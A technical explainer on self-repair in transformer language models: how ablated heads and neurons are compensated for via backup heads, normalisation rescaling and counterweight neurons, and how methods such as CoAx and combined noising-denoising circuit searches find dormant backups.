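Models also compensate when components are damaged rather than removed. Gupta and colleagues damaged ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M by storing their weights at very low precision, a deliberately crude version of a common way to make models cheaper to run. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. In the same kind of test, the larger models compensated less. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, and from 41% in OPT-125M to 98% in OPT-6.7B.

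Repair has limits even in small models. When Gupta and colleagues removed a random half of the eligible heads, average repair stayed near zero and showed no clear trend with model size. Removing that many heads also removes some that would otherwise have compensated.

### Compensation or tolerance?

A model can keep working after losing a component without compensating for the loss. The component may have contributed little, or the right answer may have been far enough ahead to stay ahead without it. Pythia-12B normally puts the right name ahead by 4.32 logits. In a version of the experiment that removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits, the lead fell by about 0.38. On an average prompt, the right name would still be ahead by about 3.9 logits, so the model would give the same answer even though it didn't compensate for three quarters of the loss.

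For this reason, accuracy after ablation is weak evidence about compensation. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed one component from one layer at a time in Qwen and Falcon models that combine attention with other kinds of layer, and measured accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Many of the largest drops came from removing components in early and middle layers, while removing late components generally reduced accuracy less. The models might compensate better for the loss of late components, as Rushing and Nanda's work suggests, but those components might also contribute less, or the models might have preferred their answers by too wide a margin for the removal to change them.

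Removing several components together also does not settle whether they compensate for one another. *Accordion* (2026) describes a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of three layers at once had a smaller effect than the sum of the three separate removals, so the sum would overestimate what the extra passes contribute. *Accordion* treats this mismatch as proof that the layers' effects are not independent, but not as proof of compensation. Three steps that all need one another could produce the same result, because removing any one of them would already cause most of the damage. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, the joint loss was 1.9 times the sum.

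A more direct test is to stop other components from responding, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup name movers. If the model tolerates the loss without compensating, preventing a response should change nothing. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads again while holding two groups of heads at their outputs from the intact model. These were the heads whose contributions had grown most after the first removal, and suppression heads, which normally lower the correct name's logit, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

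In Pythia-410M, the loss went from −0.07 to 0.73 logits, close to the full 0.80 that the retrieval heads had contributed. The model had survived because other heads changed what they were doing. The loss also grew in the other five models. (The 1.4B figure is less reliable, because holding the heads fixed also slightly reduced the amount of damage.)

The test measures repair only approximately. In the 2.8B model, preventing the responses caused a loss of 1.77 logits, twice the direct effect that was removed. Some of that loss must come from the frozen outputs' effects on later components, in addition to the missing compensation.

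Compensating heads can also substitute for one another. When Gupta and colleagues selected heads for the test, a single backup head in the 1B model supplied at least 90% of the positive response from attention heads. Holding that head fixed added only 0.10 logits to the loss, but also holding the suppression heads fixed added another 0.94. The suppression heads had barely changed when no heads were held fixed, so they probably compensate in this model only when the backup head cannot.

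In the 12B model, the changes in the remaining attention heads added up to only 0.07 logits, but holding 34 of these heads fixed increased the loss by 0.30. Some heads therefore still compensate, while others may respond in the opposite direction and cancel much of their effect. Gupta and colleagues propose this cancellation as one explanation for the weaker compensation in large models but have not tested it.

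## What makes other components compensate?

A model can compensate for a lost component in several ways, not all of which involve another component taking over. Some compensation is a side effect of how transformers calculate logits. Some occurs because components that normally counteract the removed one have less to counteract once it is gone. Researchers disagree about how much of the rest comes from true backups, which would be inactive in the intact model and become active only after damage.

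### Rescaling the final vector

Before a transformer converts its final vector into logits, it normalises the vector, dividing it by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits.

Removing a head's output often shortens the residual stream because, as Rushing and Nanda point out, the output often points the same way as the rest of the stream. A replacement taken from unrelated text is unlikely to point that way and restore the length. They checked this with a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head helped most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

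For a head with no other components after it, they derive the effect exactly. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 12, measured relative to the average token, and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.24 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so almost half of the drop is offset without any component changing its output.

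Rescaling matters much less for a logit difference. It multiplies all logits by the same factor, so the 2% that adds 0.24 to a logit of 12 adds only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56. That was the intact model's logit difference in the original IOI experiments. Rescaling also cannot change which token has the highest logit.

To estimate how much rescaling contributes to self-repair, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP blocks, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to rescaling. On each head's top 2% of tokens, rescaling restored around 30% of the head's direct effect on average in many layers. If a model repaired 60% of a head's direct effect in total, and rescaling restored 30%, rescaling would account for half of the repair.

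The 30% is also a rough figure, because Rushing and Nanda capped each token's value at 100%. Rescaling often restored more than that, so the average could come from rescaling overcompensating on 30% of tokens and doing nothing on the others. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

Rescaling does not explain the backup heads in the IOI circuit. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the signal they use to identify backups became clearer.

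### Neurons that stop cancelling a signal

Some neurons partly cancel the output of earlier heads. Removing a head leaves such a neuron with nothing to cancel, which offsets part of the damage. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

The neuron can compensate for the head's removal only if it responds to the head's output. If an earlier component drives both, the neuron will keep lowering the answer's logit after the head is gone, and the logit will fall by the full amount the head contributed.

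McGrath and colleagues found erasure in whole MLP blocks, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. They removed an attention head just before the last MLP block of Pythia-160M and kept the 2% of tokens on which that block compensated most. For each token, they then identified the neuron that contributed most to the compensation. Most of these neurons lowered the right answer's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the removal. The MLP block as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only its total direct effect would have hidden the erasure.

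A single neuron can account for a substantial part of the repair. Rushing and Nanda removed a head from layer 30 of Llama-7B and examined the last MLP block, which has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the tokens they tested, one neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

The neurons that compensate usually differ from token to token. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. One possible reason is that each neuron suppresses its own set of related words, as other researchers have found in GPT-2 models.

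These results show that erasure neurons exist, but they don't show how much of the repair those neurons account for. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last block also changed slightly, some helping the repair and some hurting it, so the contributions of the top few can add up to more than the block's total repair. In Llama-7B, typically only the top-ranked neuron was an erasure neuron.

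### Heads that suppress the current prediction

Attention heads can compensate in a similar way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of a word the model is about to predict if that word already appears in the text.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream at the last word. A copy-suppression head later in the network reads this prediction, attends to the earlier "Mary" and lowers its logit. If a researcher removes the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so the head suppresses it less. The head can compensate this way without detecting that anything is wrong. The negative name movers behave like this.

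However, a head that stops subtracting can only raise its contribution to zero. Copy suppression therefore does not directly explain why one negative name mover began to support the right answer, or why the eight backup name movers nearly tripled their positive contribution.

### Turning a signal down gradually

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but an October 2026 preprint, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, proposes one. It argues that certain components always respond in proportion to a signal from earlier in the network, and that ablation only reveals this by changing the signal. Full removal cannot test this idea because it shows only the end point, so the researchers reduced a signal step by step.

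The researchers used four instruction-following models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each prompt contains a statement and asks whether it is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differs only in the answer it asserts, and kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They scored each model by its margin, the average logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one.

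The experiments test directions, which are finer units than components. A direction is a fixed vector that part of the model adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. Most of the directions tested were single MLP neurons. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carried more than half of the verdict. Giving Llama's core neuron its value from the opposite statement reduced the combined margin for a pair from 7.78 to 3.67.

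The dose is the amount of the core's true-or-false signal that is present. If a is a core neuron's activation on the current statement, a′ its activation on the partner statement and m the midpoint between them, the researchers set the activation to

m + dose × (a − a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 removes the signal that distinguishes true from false, and a dose of −1 inverts it by giving the neuron its value on the partner statement. If the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, doses of 1, 0 and −1 set it to 6, 4 and 2 on the true statement.

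In a standard ablation, the experimenter doesn't choose the dose. In this example, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is well past full inversion, and +2 on the false statement, which makes the signal stronger than normal. If the activations were 4.5 and 3.5, zero ablation would give doses of −8 and +8. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced, while the dose in resample ablation depends on the replacement prompt. Some of the variation in self-repair between tokens may therefore be variation in dose.

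The researchers held the core at a given dose and measured how much each later direction contributed to the right verdict. They replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core was set to the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. This drop is the direction's contribution, E, which is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Unlike a direct effect, E includes effects that pass through later components, so it can also detect compensation far from the output.

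### A line or a switch?

For most of the directions, the contribution changed in proportion to the dose:

E = own + γ × dose

The first term, "own", is what the direction contributes when the core's signal is gone. The slope, γ (gamma), is how strongly the direction responds to that signal. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes less as the core's signal grows, and one with a positive slope is a relay.

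Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model is a counterweight, with an own value of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398. The table compares its fitted line with a hypothetical switch whose response has the same end points but stays flat until the core's signal is completely gone.

| Dose | Fitted line | Hypothetical switch |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (intact) | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| ½ | −0.59 | −0.79 |
| 0 (signal removed) | −0.39 | −0.79 |
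| −½ | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| −1 (signal inverted) | +0.01 | +0.01 |

In the intact model, the neuron lowers the margin for the right verdict by 0.79. This effect shrinks as the core's signal weakens and is gone when the signal is fully inverted, by which point the model has regained 0.80 of margin from this neuron. Measuring only the end points would not show whether the neuron responded gradually or only past some threshold.

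The researchers fitted each line using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at ½ and −½. For the Mistral neuron, the new measurements differed from the line by at most 2.1% of its full range. The switch in the table differs from the line by about 25% of the range at both doses.

Across all four models, the median error was 9% of a direction's range. The out-of-sample R² was between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means doing no better than predicting the average.

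Of the 81 directions that could receive the core's signal, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) met the test for following the law. The test required only a slope reliably different from zero, so a direction could pass even if a line fit its data poorly. A line with a single own value explained only 7% of the variation for one of the 68, in Qwen. The good predictions depended on giving each direction separate own values for true and false statements. With a shared value, the out-of-sample R² for Mistral was −0.41, which is worse than predicting the average.

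*Every Ablation Is a Dose* also scored its predictions against averages over hundreds of statements. If a neuron switched on at a different dose for each statement, its average response could still be close to a line. The results are good evidence against a switch with one fixed threshold, but weaker evidence that the response to each statement is linear. The paper also notes that other smooth curves could fit.

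The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Beyond that range, most responses level off. At a dose of −7, the line for the Mistral neuron predicts a contribution of 2.39, but the measured values were 1.44 on true statements and 1.73 on false ones.

The researchers ran the same kind of experiment on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where their intervention could reach ten heads. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The researchers conclude that the circuit's backup behaviour comes from a response that was already active before the name movers were removed.

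### Can a backup be dormant and already responding?

Gong and colleagues instead describe backups as a dormant branch of the circuit that activates when the primary heads are removed. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, the same potential influence on the output and no effect when removed. Only the backup starts to affect the output after the primary heads are removed.

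This proof does not require a switch. For example, a primary component could contribute 1 and a backup could contribute 1 minus the primary's contribution. In the intact model, the backup contributes 0, so removing it changes nothing. If the primary's contribution drops to 0.5, the backup contributes the other 0.5, and if the primary is removed, the backup contributes 1. The backup is dormant in Gong and colleagues' sense, but its contribution rises linearly as the primary's falls.

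Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral behaves roughly like this. It has an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. According to its fitted line, it contributes 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 when the core's signal is gone and 0.188 when the signal is inverted. Ablating it in the intact model would suggest that it does nothing for this task.

The two accounts differ only in what they predict when the signal weakens slightly. If a backup responds only once the signal falls to a threshold, its contribution should stay the same until then, whereas if it always responds to the signal, its contribution should change immediately. Both accounts are compatible with a contribution near zero in the intact model.

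Existing IOI results are closer to a gradual response than to a single threshold. Gong and colleagues found that backup heads mattered more after one name mover was lost, and more again after a second and a third. A backup that responded only after all three were lost would not show this pattern. But the number of missing heads is a crude measure of how much was lost, and the gradual increase could come from different backups having different thresholds.

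The term "counterweight" refers to the slope, so a counterweight can support the right answer in the intact model and support it more after damage. For example, neuron 8705 in layer 29 of Mistral is a counterweight whose line rises from +0.20 in the intact model to +0.25 when the core's signal is gone. All seven IOI heads are counterweights, but this does not mean that all seven were opposing "Mary". The eight documented backups together already added 0.57 directly to the logit difference.

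Separate evidence suggests that the responses do not depend on ablation. The researchers used the models' weights alone to measure how closely the vector a core neuron writes matches what each later direction reads. Directions with a closer match generally had steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models. However, the match does not distinguish counterweights from relays. It also predicts the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, so it isn't specific to compensation.

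Even if the law is right, counterweights may not account for most self-repair. When the core was inverted, the main counterweight in Gemma restored 17% of the margin lost on true statements and 25% of that lost on false ones. In Llama, disabling the main counterweight lowered the remaining margin on true statements by only 1.7%, from 1.44 to 1.42.

The experiments also cover only one true-or-false task and one position in the text, where the model gives its verdict. The researchers chose directions whose outputs strongly promote or suppress readable words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to that selection, and less readable directions could behave differently. The experiments leave open whether the law extends to other tasks, including those that require longer answers.

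### Why the 30% and 4.5% figures can both be right

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the changes in the counterweights it checked. Rushing and Nanda's 30% measures something different, so the two results need not conflict.

Rushing and Nanda measured how much of a removed head's direct effect comes back through rescaling. The dose experiments measured how much of the change in one later neuron's contribution comes from rescaling that neuron's output. In Qwen, a dose of −7 raised the main counterweight's contribution on true statements from −2.86 to +4.08, a change of 6.94. The final vector had grown at that dose, so normalisation multiplied everything in it by 0.89. That factor alone would raise −2.86 by 0.315, which is 4.5% of the change. At a dose of −1, rescaling accounted for at most 0.6% of the change in any of the three neurons checked.

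A positive scaling factor cannot change a contribution's sign, so normalisation cannot be the main reason these neurons' contributions changed sign. This result does not carry over to ordinary ablation, because removing a head usually shortens the final vector. The dose experiments instead replaced one signal with another, which often left the vector about as long or made it longer. The researchers say that anyone who deletes components should still control for normalisation.

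### Why would training produce compensation?

McGrath and colleagues note that the ability to survive the loss of attention heads looks like a waste of parameters, because nobody removes heads in normal use. Some compensation may not need a purpose. Rescaling, for instance, results from a normalisation step that models use for other reasons. Rushing and Nanda warn that other cases may be side effects of putting a model into states that no input would produce.

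Standing responses seem to arise before models learn to follow instructions. The four models in the dose experiments all had the same counterweights in their base versions, which had gone through only the initial training on text. In Mistral, the counterweights restored about 24% of the lost margin in the base version and 8–11% in the instruction-following one. Any explanation based on training therefore has to apply to ordinary next-word prediction.

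**Dropout** is the explanation with the clearest evidence against it, since the Chinchilla model compensated despite being trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training updates may occasionally break a component, creating a "natural dropout". This could have a similar effect to dropout, because a network with backups would keep working while the component recovered.

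**Hedging.** Training penalises a language model heavily for being confident and wrong, so a component that reduces confidence can be useful. Suppose a model chooses between two names and is right 90% of the time. If it always gives its choice a probability of 99%, its average training loss is 0.47. If it gives 90%, the loss is 0.33. A component could lower the probability from 99% to 90% by reducing the chosen name's lead by about 2.4 logits. If the heads that produced the lead were removed, the same component would reduce it by less, and the model would seem to repair itself.

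Hedging would explain why a network contains counterweights without assuming that it benefits from surviving damage. It also fits a gradual response, since a larger lead needs more restraint. But the evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues only speculated that the negative name movers hedge, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether erasure makes a model's confidence more accurate. Researchers could test hedging by removing the counterweights and checking whether the model becomes overconfident on statements it gets wrong. The dose experiments cannot show this, because they include only pairs that the model judged correctly.

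Under the **iterative inference** hypothesis, each layer updates a draft of the final answer in the residual stream to reduce the remaining error. Rushing and Nanda describe how this could produce backups. An early component writes a signal to the stream that a name should be copied. The first head able to copy the name does so, and probably also writes a signal that the copying is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the early signal is still in the stream and can activate a later head with the same ability.

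Several of their experiments support parts of this account. They added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium to that head's own input, as if an earlier head had already produced it. The more they added, the less the head contributed. They also gave the backup name movers in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. On more general text, backup heads sometimes copy names even in the intact model.

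Other results fit iterative inference less well. Some heads contributed more, not less, when they received their own output. Previous-token heads and induction heads may have no backups at all. Parts of the IOI circuit also depend on several specialised heads working in sequence, which is hard to reconcile with many interchangeable heads each improving the same prediction. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be too basic or too resource-intensive for a model to solve iteratively. On current evidence, iterative inference plausibly explains the name movers and their backups, but not attention heads in general.

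## How can backup components be found?

Removing components one at a time is an unreliable way to find backups, because a backup may do nothing until another component is gone. Suppose a model has a primary head and a backup head, and an experimenter measures the logit difference in four conditions:

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| none | 4 | 0 |
| primary | 3.5 | 0.5 |
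| backup | 4 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 4 |

The two separate losses add up to 0.5, but removing both heads causes a loss of 4. The other 3.5 is the interaction between the heads, which can't be seen by removing either head alone. An experimenter who tested only one head at a time would conclude that the primary head provides an eighth of the behaviour and the backup none.

Removing the backup head does not lower performance while the primary head is present, but lowers it by 3.5 once the primary head has been removed. Removing the primary head lowers performance by 0.5 while the backup is present and by 4 once the backup has been removed, which is also a difference of 3.5. Because the interaction is the same in both directions, it shows that each head can compensate for the loss of the other, but not which one normally performs the function. Identifying that head requires another measurement, such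 as each head's direct effect in the intact model.

Testing every pair of heads would catch this case. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs, which is manageable, but Llama 3.1 8B has more than half a million. Testing pairs could also miss a backup that responds only when two primary heads are both missing.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Another approach is to ask how a component combines its inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of the AND and OR gates introduced earlier and a third kind, the ADDER gate, to which each input contributes its own share. The researchers built a toy transformer in which two heads feed one later component. Each head outputs 1, except that head 2 outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version.

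| Heads present | AND output | OR output | ADDER output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| head 1 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| head 2 only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising finds the inputs to the AND gate but misses those to the OR gate, and denoising does the opposite. Both find the inputs to the ADDER gate, because each head changes the gate's output independently.

Most automated circuit searches use noising, and how many of an OR gate's inputs they keep depends on the search method. ACDC, a greedy method, tests edges one at a time and deletes those that seem not to matter. It deletes one input to the OR gate because the other is still there, then keeps the remaining one because deleting it would break the behaviour. Which input it keeps depends on the search order. EdgePruning learns which edges to keep by optimising over all of them at once, and it also tends to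 keep one input. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all the other edges are in place. Neither input seems to matter while the other is intact, so EAP drops both.

Chen and colleagues changed all three methods to combine noising and denoising. In ACDC, for example, they added an edge's effects under noising and denoising before deciding whether to keep it. Running the two searches separately also lets them sort the edges into three types. AND edges appear only in the noising circuit, OR edges only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER edges in both. This only works if the two circuits are about the same size. If the denoising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the smaller noising circuit leaves out, and these will look like OR edges.

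Chen and colleagues tested the combined method in GPT-2 small on IOI and two other tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found with both kinds of intervention did more damage than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. The gap was largest for EAP, as expected, because EAP misses OR gates completely. For ACDC and EdgePruning, however, the combined circuits were only about as faithful as the originals, since finding the second input to an OR gate does not raise a circuit's faithfulness score. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to show an advantage over existing circuits, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

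In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. The three name movers fed the output through an ADDER gate, even though removing all three barely changes the answer. The search probably found an ADDER gate there because it cuts edges instead of removing whole heads. Cutting the edge from a name mover to the output removes its direct contribution but leaves the inputs to later heads unchanged, so nothing triggers the backups.

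Denoising can miss backups for a related reason. It restores a component's saved output from the clean run. Both inputs to an OR gate are on in that run, but a backup that writes nothing while the primary head is working has no useful output to restore. The documented backup name movers fall between these two cases, since in the intact model they already make about a third of the direct contribution they make once the primary heads are ablated.

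### Measuring importance after a removal

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, to find components that become important only after others are gone. The analyst chooses a set of primary heads, and the method scores every other head in four steps:

1. Ablate the head alone and record how the logits change.
2. Ablate all the primary heads together and record the new logits.
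3. Ablate the head as well and record how the logits change from step 2.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

If "size" meant the loss in logit difference, the backup in the worked example would score 3.5 − 0 = 3.5. An irrelevant head would score 0. A head whose removal lowers the logit difference by 2 in both conditions would also score 0, because the score measures only the increase in a head's importance.

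The actual measure of size doesn't require knowing the right answer. It is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model:

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, vᵢ is the change in its logit, and v̄ is the weighted average change. Suppose the model gives "Mary" and "John" 50% each. An ablation that lowers only Mary's logit by 2 has a size of 1, while one that lowers both logits by 2 has a size of 0 because the probabilities stay the same. The measure ignores direction, so a head that hurts the right answer more after the removal can get a high score.

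The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of heads. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the whole calculation took six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts.

### Why the intact model may not be enough

To prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head, Gong and colleagues construct an example. Let q be 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 after their removal, and let b be the backup's activation, which is normally 1. The output is

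q + (1 − q) × b

Another head, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula. In the intact model, q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating b or n alone changes nothing, and the gradient of the output is zero for both. Any score based only on a head's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect is therefore the same for b and n. Once the primary heads are removed, the output equals b, so ablating b lowers it from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

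The proof covers measurements of one head at a time. It does not rule out finding backups by comparing heads with one another in the intact model, or by using knowledge of what the primary heads do.

A further result explains what CoAx measures when there are several primary heads. For a candidate u and two primary heads A and B, the change in u's effect is exactly

I(u, A) + I(u, B) + I(u, A, B)

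where I stands for an interaction. The three-way term is the part of the joint effect left over after subtracting the individual effects and all the pairwise interactions. Suppose that any one of the three heads is enough for a full score of 4. Removing one or two of them costs nothing, so every pairwise interaction is 0. Removing all three costs 4, so the three-way interaction is 4. A search through pairs would find nothing, but CoAx removes A and B together and sees u's effect grow from 0 to 4. With more primary heads, the sum includes every combination of them with u. CoAx measures only the total, in which positive and negative terms can cancel.

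### Recovering the IOI backups

To test CoAx on the IOI circuit, Gong and colleagues supplied the three name movers as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored the rankings by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores about 0.5.

They compared CoAx with attribution patching, which estimates ablation effects from gradients, and with AtP\*, a corrected version that Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) developed to reduce the number of important components that attribution patching misses. They calculated each measure in the intact model, again without the name movers, and then as the growth between the two:

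| Measure | Intact model | Name movers removed | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ablation effect | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP\* | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

The best of these intact-model scores is 0.665, compared with 0.941 for CoAx. AtP\* does almost as well as CoAx when it also compares the two conditions, so most of the improvement comes from the comparison, not from the way CoAx measures effects. Including interactions beyond pairs made little difference here, since a version limited to pairs scored 0.927. (These are the figures in the current version of the paper; the first version gave different ones.)

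Despite the score of 0.941, only four of the eight documented backup heads were in the top eight, and six were in the top twenty. AtP\* in the intact model had none of them in its top eight. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be undocumented backups.

The ranking depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage caused by removing them, and in how much they changed the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the average ROC-AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. So the backups stand out because the name movers in particular are missing, not because of the amount of damage to the model.

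The test could be called circular, because researchers originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set using only the intact model, choosing heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little directly. CoAx scored 0.983 on this set of five heads, three of which were among the documented eight.

Simpler methods also recovered the documented backups well. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name scored 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their activity varies with that of the name movers scored 0.93. Neither requires an ablation. The attention measure works only if the researcher knows what a name mover does, but the activity measure, like CoAx, needs only the list of primary heads.

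### Do the selected heads do the backups' job?

Matching a list of heads is weaker evidence than showing that those heads sustain the behaviour. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the top eight CoAx heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and an average of 0.27 for random heads. The heads that CoAx selected clearly matter after the removal, but the size of the drop does not show whether a method has found the right heads, because freezing the top eight AtP\* heads, none of them a documented backup, lowered the logit difference by 1.36.

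Adding the top eight CoAx heads to a circuit without backups also makes it behave more like the model. Incompleteness, measured as the difference between the effects of removing the name movers from the circuit and from the whole model, fell from 0.47 to 0.24. It fell only to 0.30 with the documented backups, and it was 0.50 with random heads. Selecting heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, lowered it further, to 0.18, although this ranking is worse at finding the documented backups.

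The most direct test of whether CoAx finds the same backups gave a weaker result. It compared removing the name movers and the eight CoAx heads with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The resulting logit differences on a prompt were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 when random heads replaced the CoAx heads. Gong and colleagues call the CoAx match close, but 0.99 is a large error when removing the name movers and documented backups lowers the logit difference by 1.30. CoAx removal matched the next-word probabilities considerably better than random removal did.

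### Beyond the documented circuit

No other circuit has a list of known backups, so Gong and colleagues measured repair directly. They tested four groups of primary heads in GPT-2 small (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads) on three prompt templates each. After removing a group, they froze each remaining head in turn and recorded the additional loss. CoAx scores from separate prompts correlated positively with this measure of repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. CoAx carries some information about repair outside the name-mover case, but these results don't show that it can reliably identify the responsible heads.

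In another experiment, Gong and colleagues tested eight models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by CoAx, then measured how well the model continued a repeated sequence of random tokens. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same induction heads along with ten random heads. The damage was 6.7 times as large on average, with each family weighted equally.

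AtP\*, which uses only the intact models, reached an average of 6.9. The experiment gives credit for choosing any important head, including heads that mattered before the induction heads were removed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that CoAx finds heads that matter for the task in other models, but not that it finds backups in those models better than other methods.

### The analyst must supply the primary set

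CoAx needs a list of primary heads to start, and finding them is a separate problem. The list can be incomplete, since the ROC-AUC was still 0.94 with only one of the three name movers. Wrong entries do more harm than missing ones. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. An analyst studying an unfamiliar behaviour would probably do better to start with one or two heads that clearly contribute than with a long list of possible ones.

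Ordinary ablation may miss even those heads if the model compensates well for their loss. Measuring direct effects avoids part of this problem but misses earlier heads that act mainly through other components.

### Attributing importance

When components can replace one another, the importance of any one of them depends on which others are present. In the worked example, removing the primary head first and then the backup gives losses of 0.5 and 3.5. Reversing the order gives 0 for the backup and 4 for the primary head. The Shapley value from game theory averages over both orders, giving 2.25 to the primary head and 1.75 to the backup. These numbers add up to the full 4, but they don't describe the intact model, in which the backup contributes nothing. Researchers reporting an importance score therefore need to state which of these conditions it refers to. Rushing and Nanda found that the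 strength of self-repair varies between prompts, so a uniform correction for it would not help.

Gradient methods introduce further errors. Attribution patching estimates the importance of all components at once by multiplying the change patching would make to each component's output by the gradient of the model's score. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the score but causes later components to subtract 1.9. The gradient combines the two effects, so the head's estimated importance is only 0.1. AtP\* repeats the calculation while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. When the blocked layer is responsible for much of the subtraction, the estimate moves closer to the head's direct contribution of 2.

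Compensation can also happen inside a single attention head. Attention weights add up to 1, so when a head attends less to one position, it attends more to others. In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) found that this redistribution can hide the importance of the original attention, and proposed a correction to the gradients. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead uses a reliability score to identify doubtful estimates and recalculates only those, adding a second-order term for the curvature that a linear estimate misses.

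These corrections can recover primary components that a simpler method would overlook, but they cannot by themselves reveal a perfectly dormant backup. In the worked example, removing only the backup causes a loss of 0, so even a perfect estimate of that loss would rank the backup with the irrelevant heads.

### Pruning a model

Pruning shrinks a model by deleting parts that seem to contribute little. If a program scores each head only once, the losses for the two heads in the worked example add up to 0.5, but deleting both heads removes the whole behaviour. Rescoring the remaining heads after each deletion avoids this underestimate, because the loss from removing the primary head rises from 0.5 to 4 once the backup is deleted.

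A deletion that doesn't change a model's performance can still make the model more fragile. Removing only the backup leaves the score at 4, but a later fault in the primary head would lower it by 4 instead of 0.5. Tests of the pruned model on ordinary prompts would not reveal this. The lost protection could matter if someone plans to prune the model further or store its weights at lower precision, since both can damage the remaining heads.

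### Removing a capability

Removing a capability requires finding the backups as well as the primary components. In the worked example, deleting the primary head leaves 3.5 of the original 4. A circuit found by noising may omit one branch of an OR gate, so deleting the entire circuit could leave the capability in place. Gong and colleagues warn that analysing the intact model can make a behaviour seem removed when the model can still produce it by another route.

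Finding one group of backups may not be enough either, since GPT-2 small still favours the right name on most prompts after losing the name movers and all eight documented backups. A more careful procedure would remove the known components, search the damaged model again, and repeat until the behaviour is gone on new prompts too.

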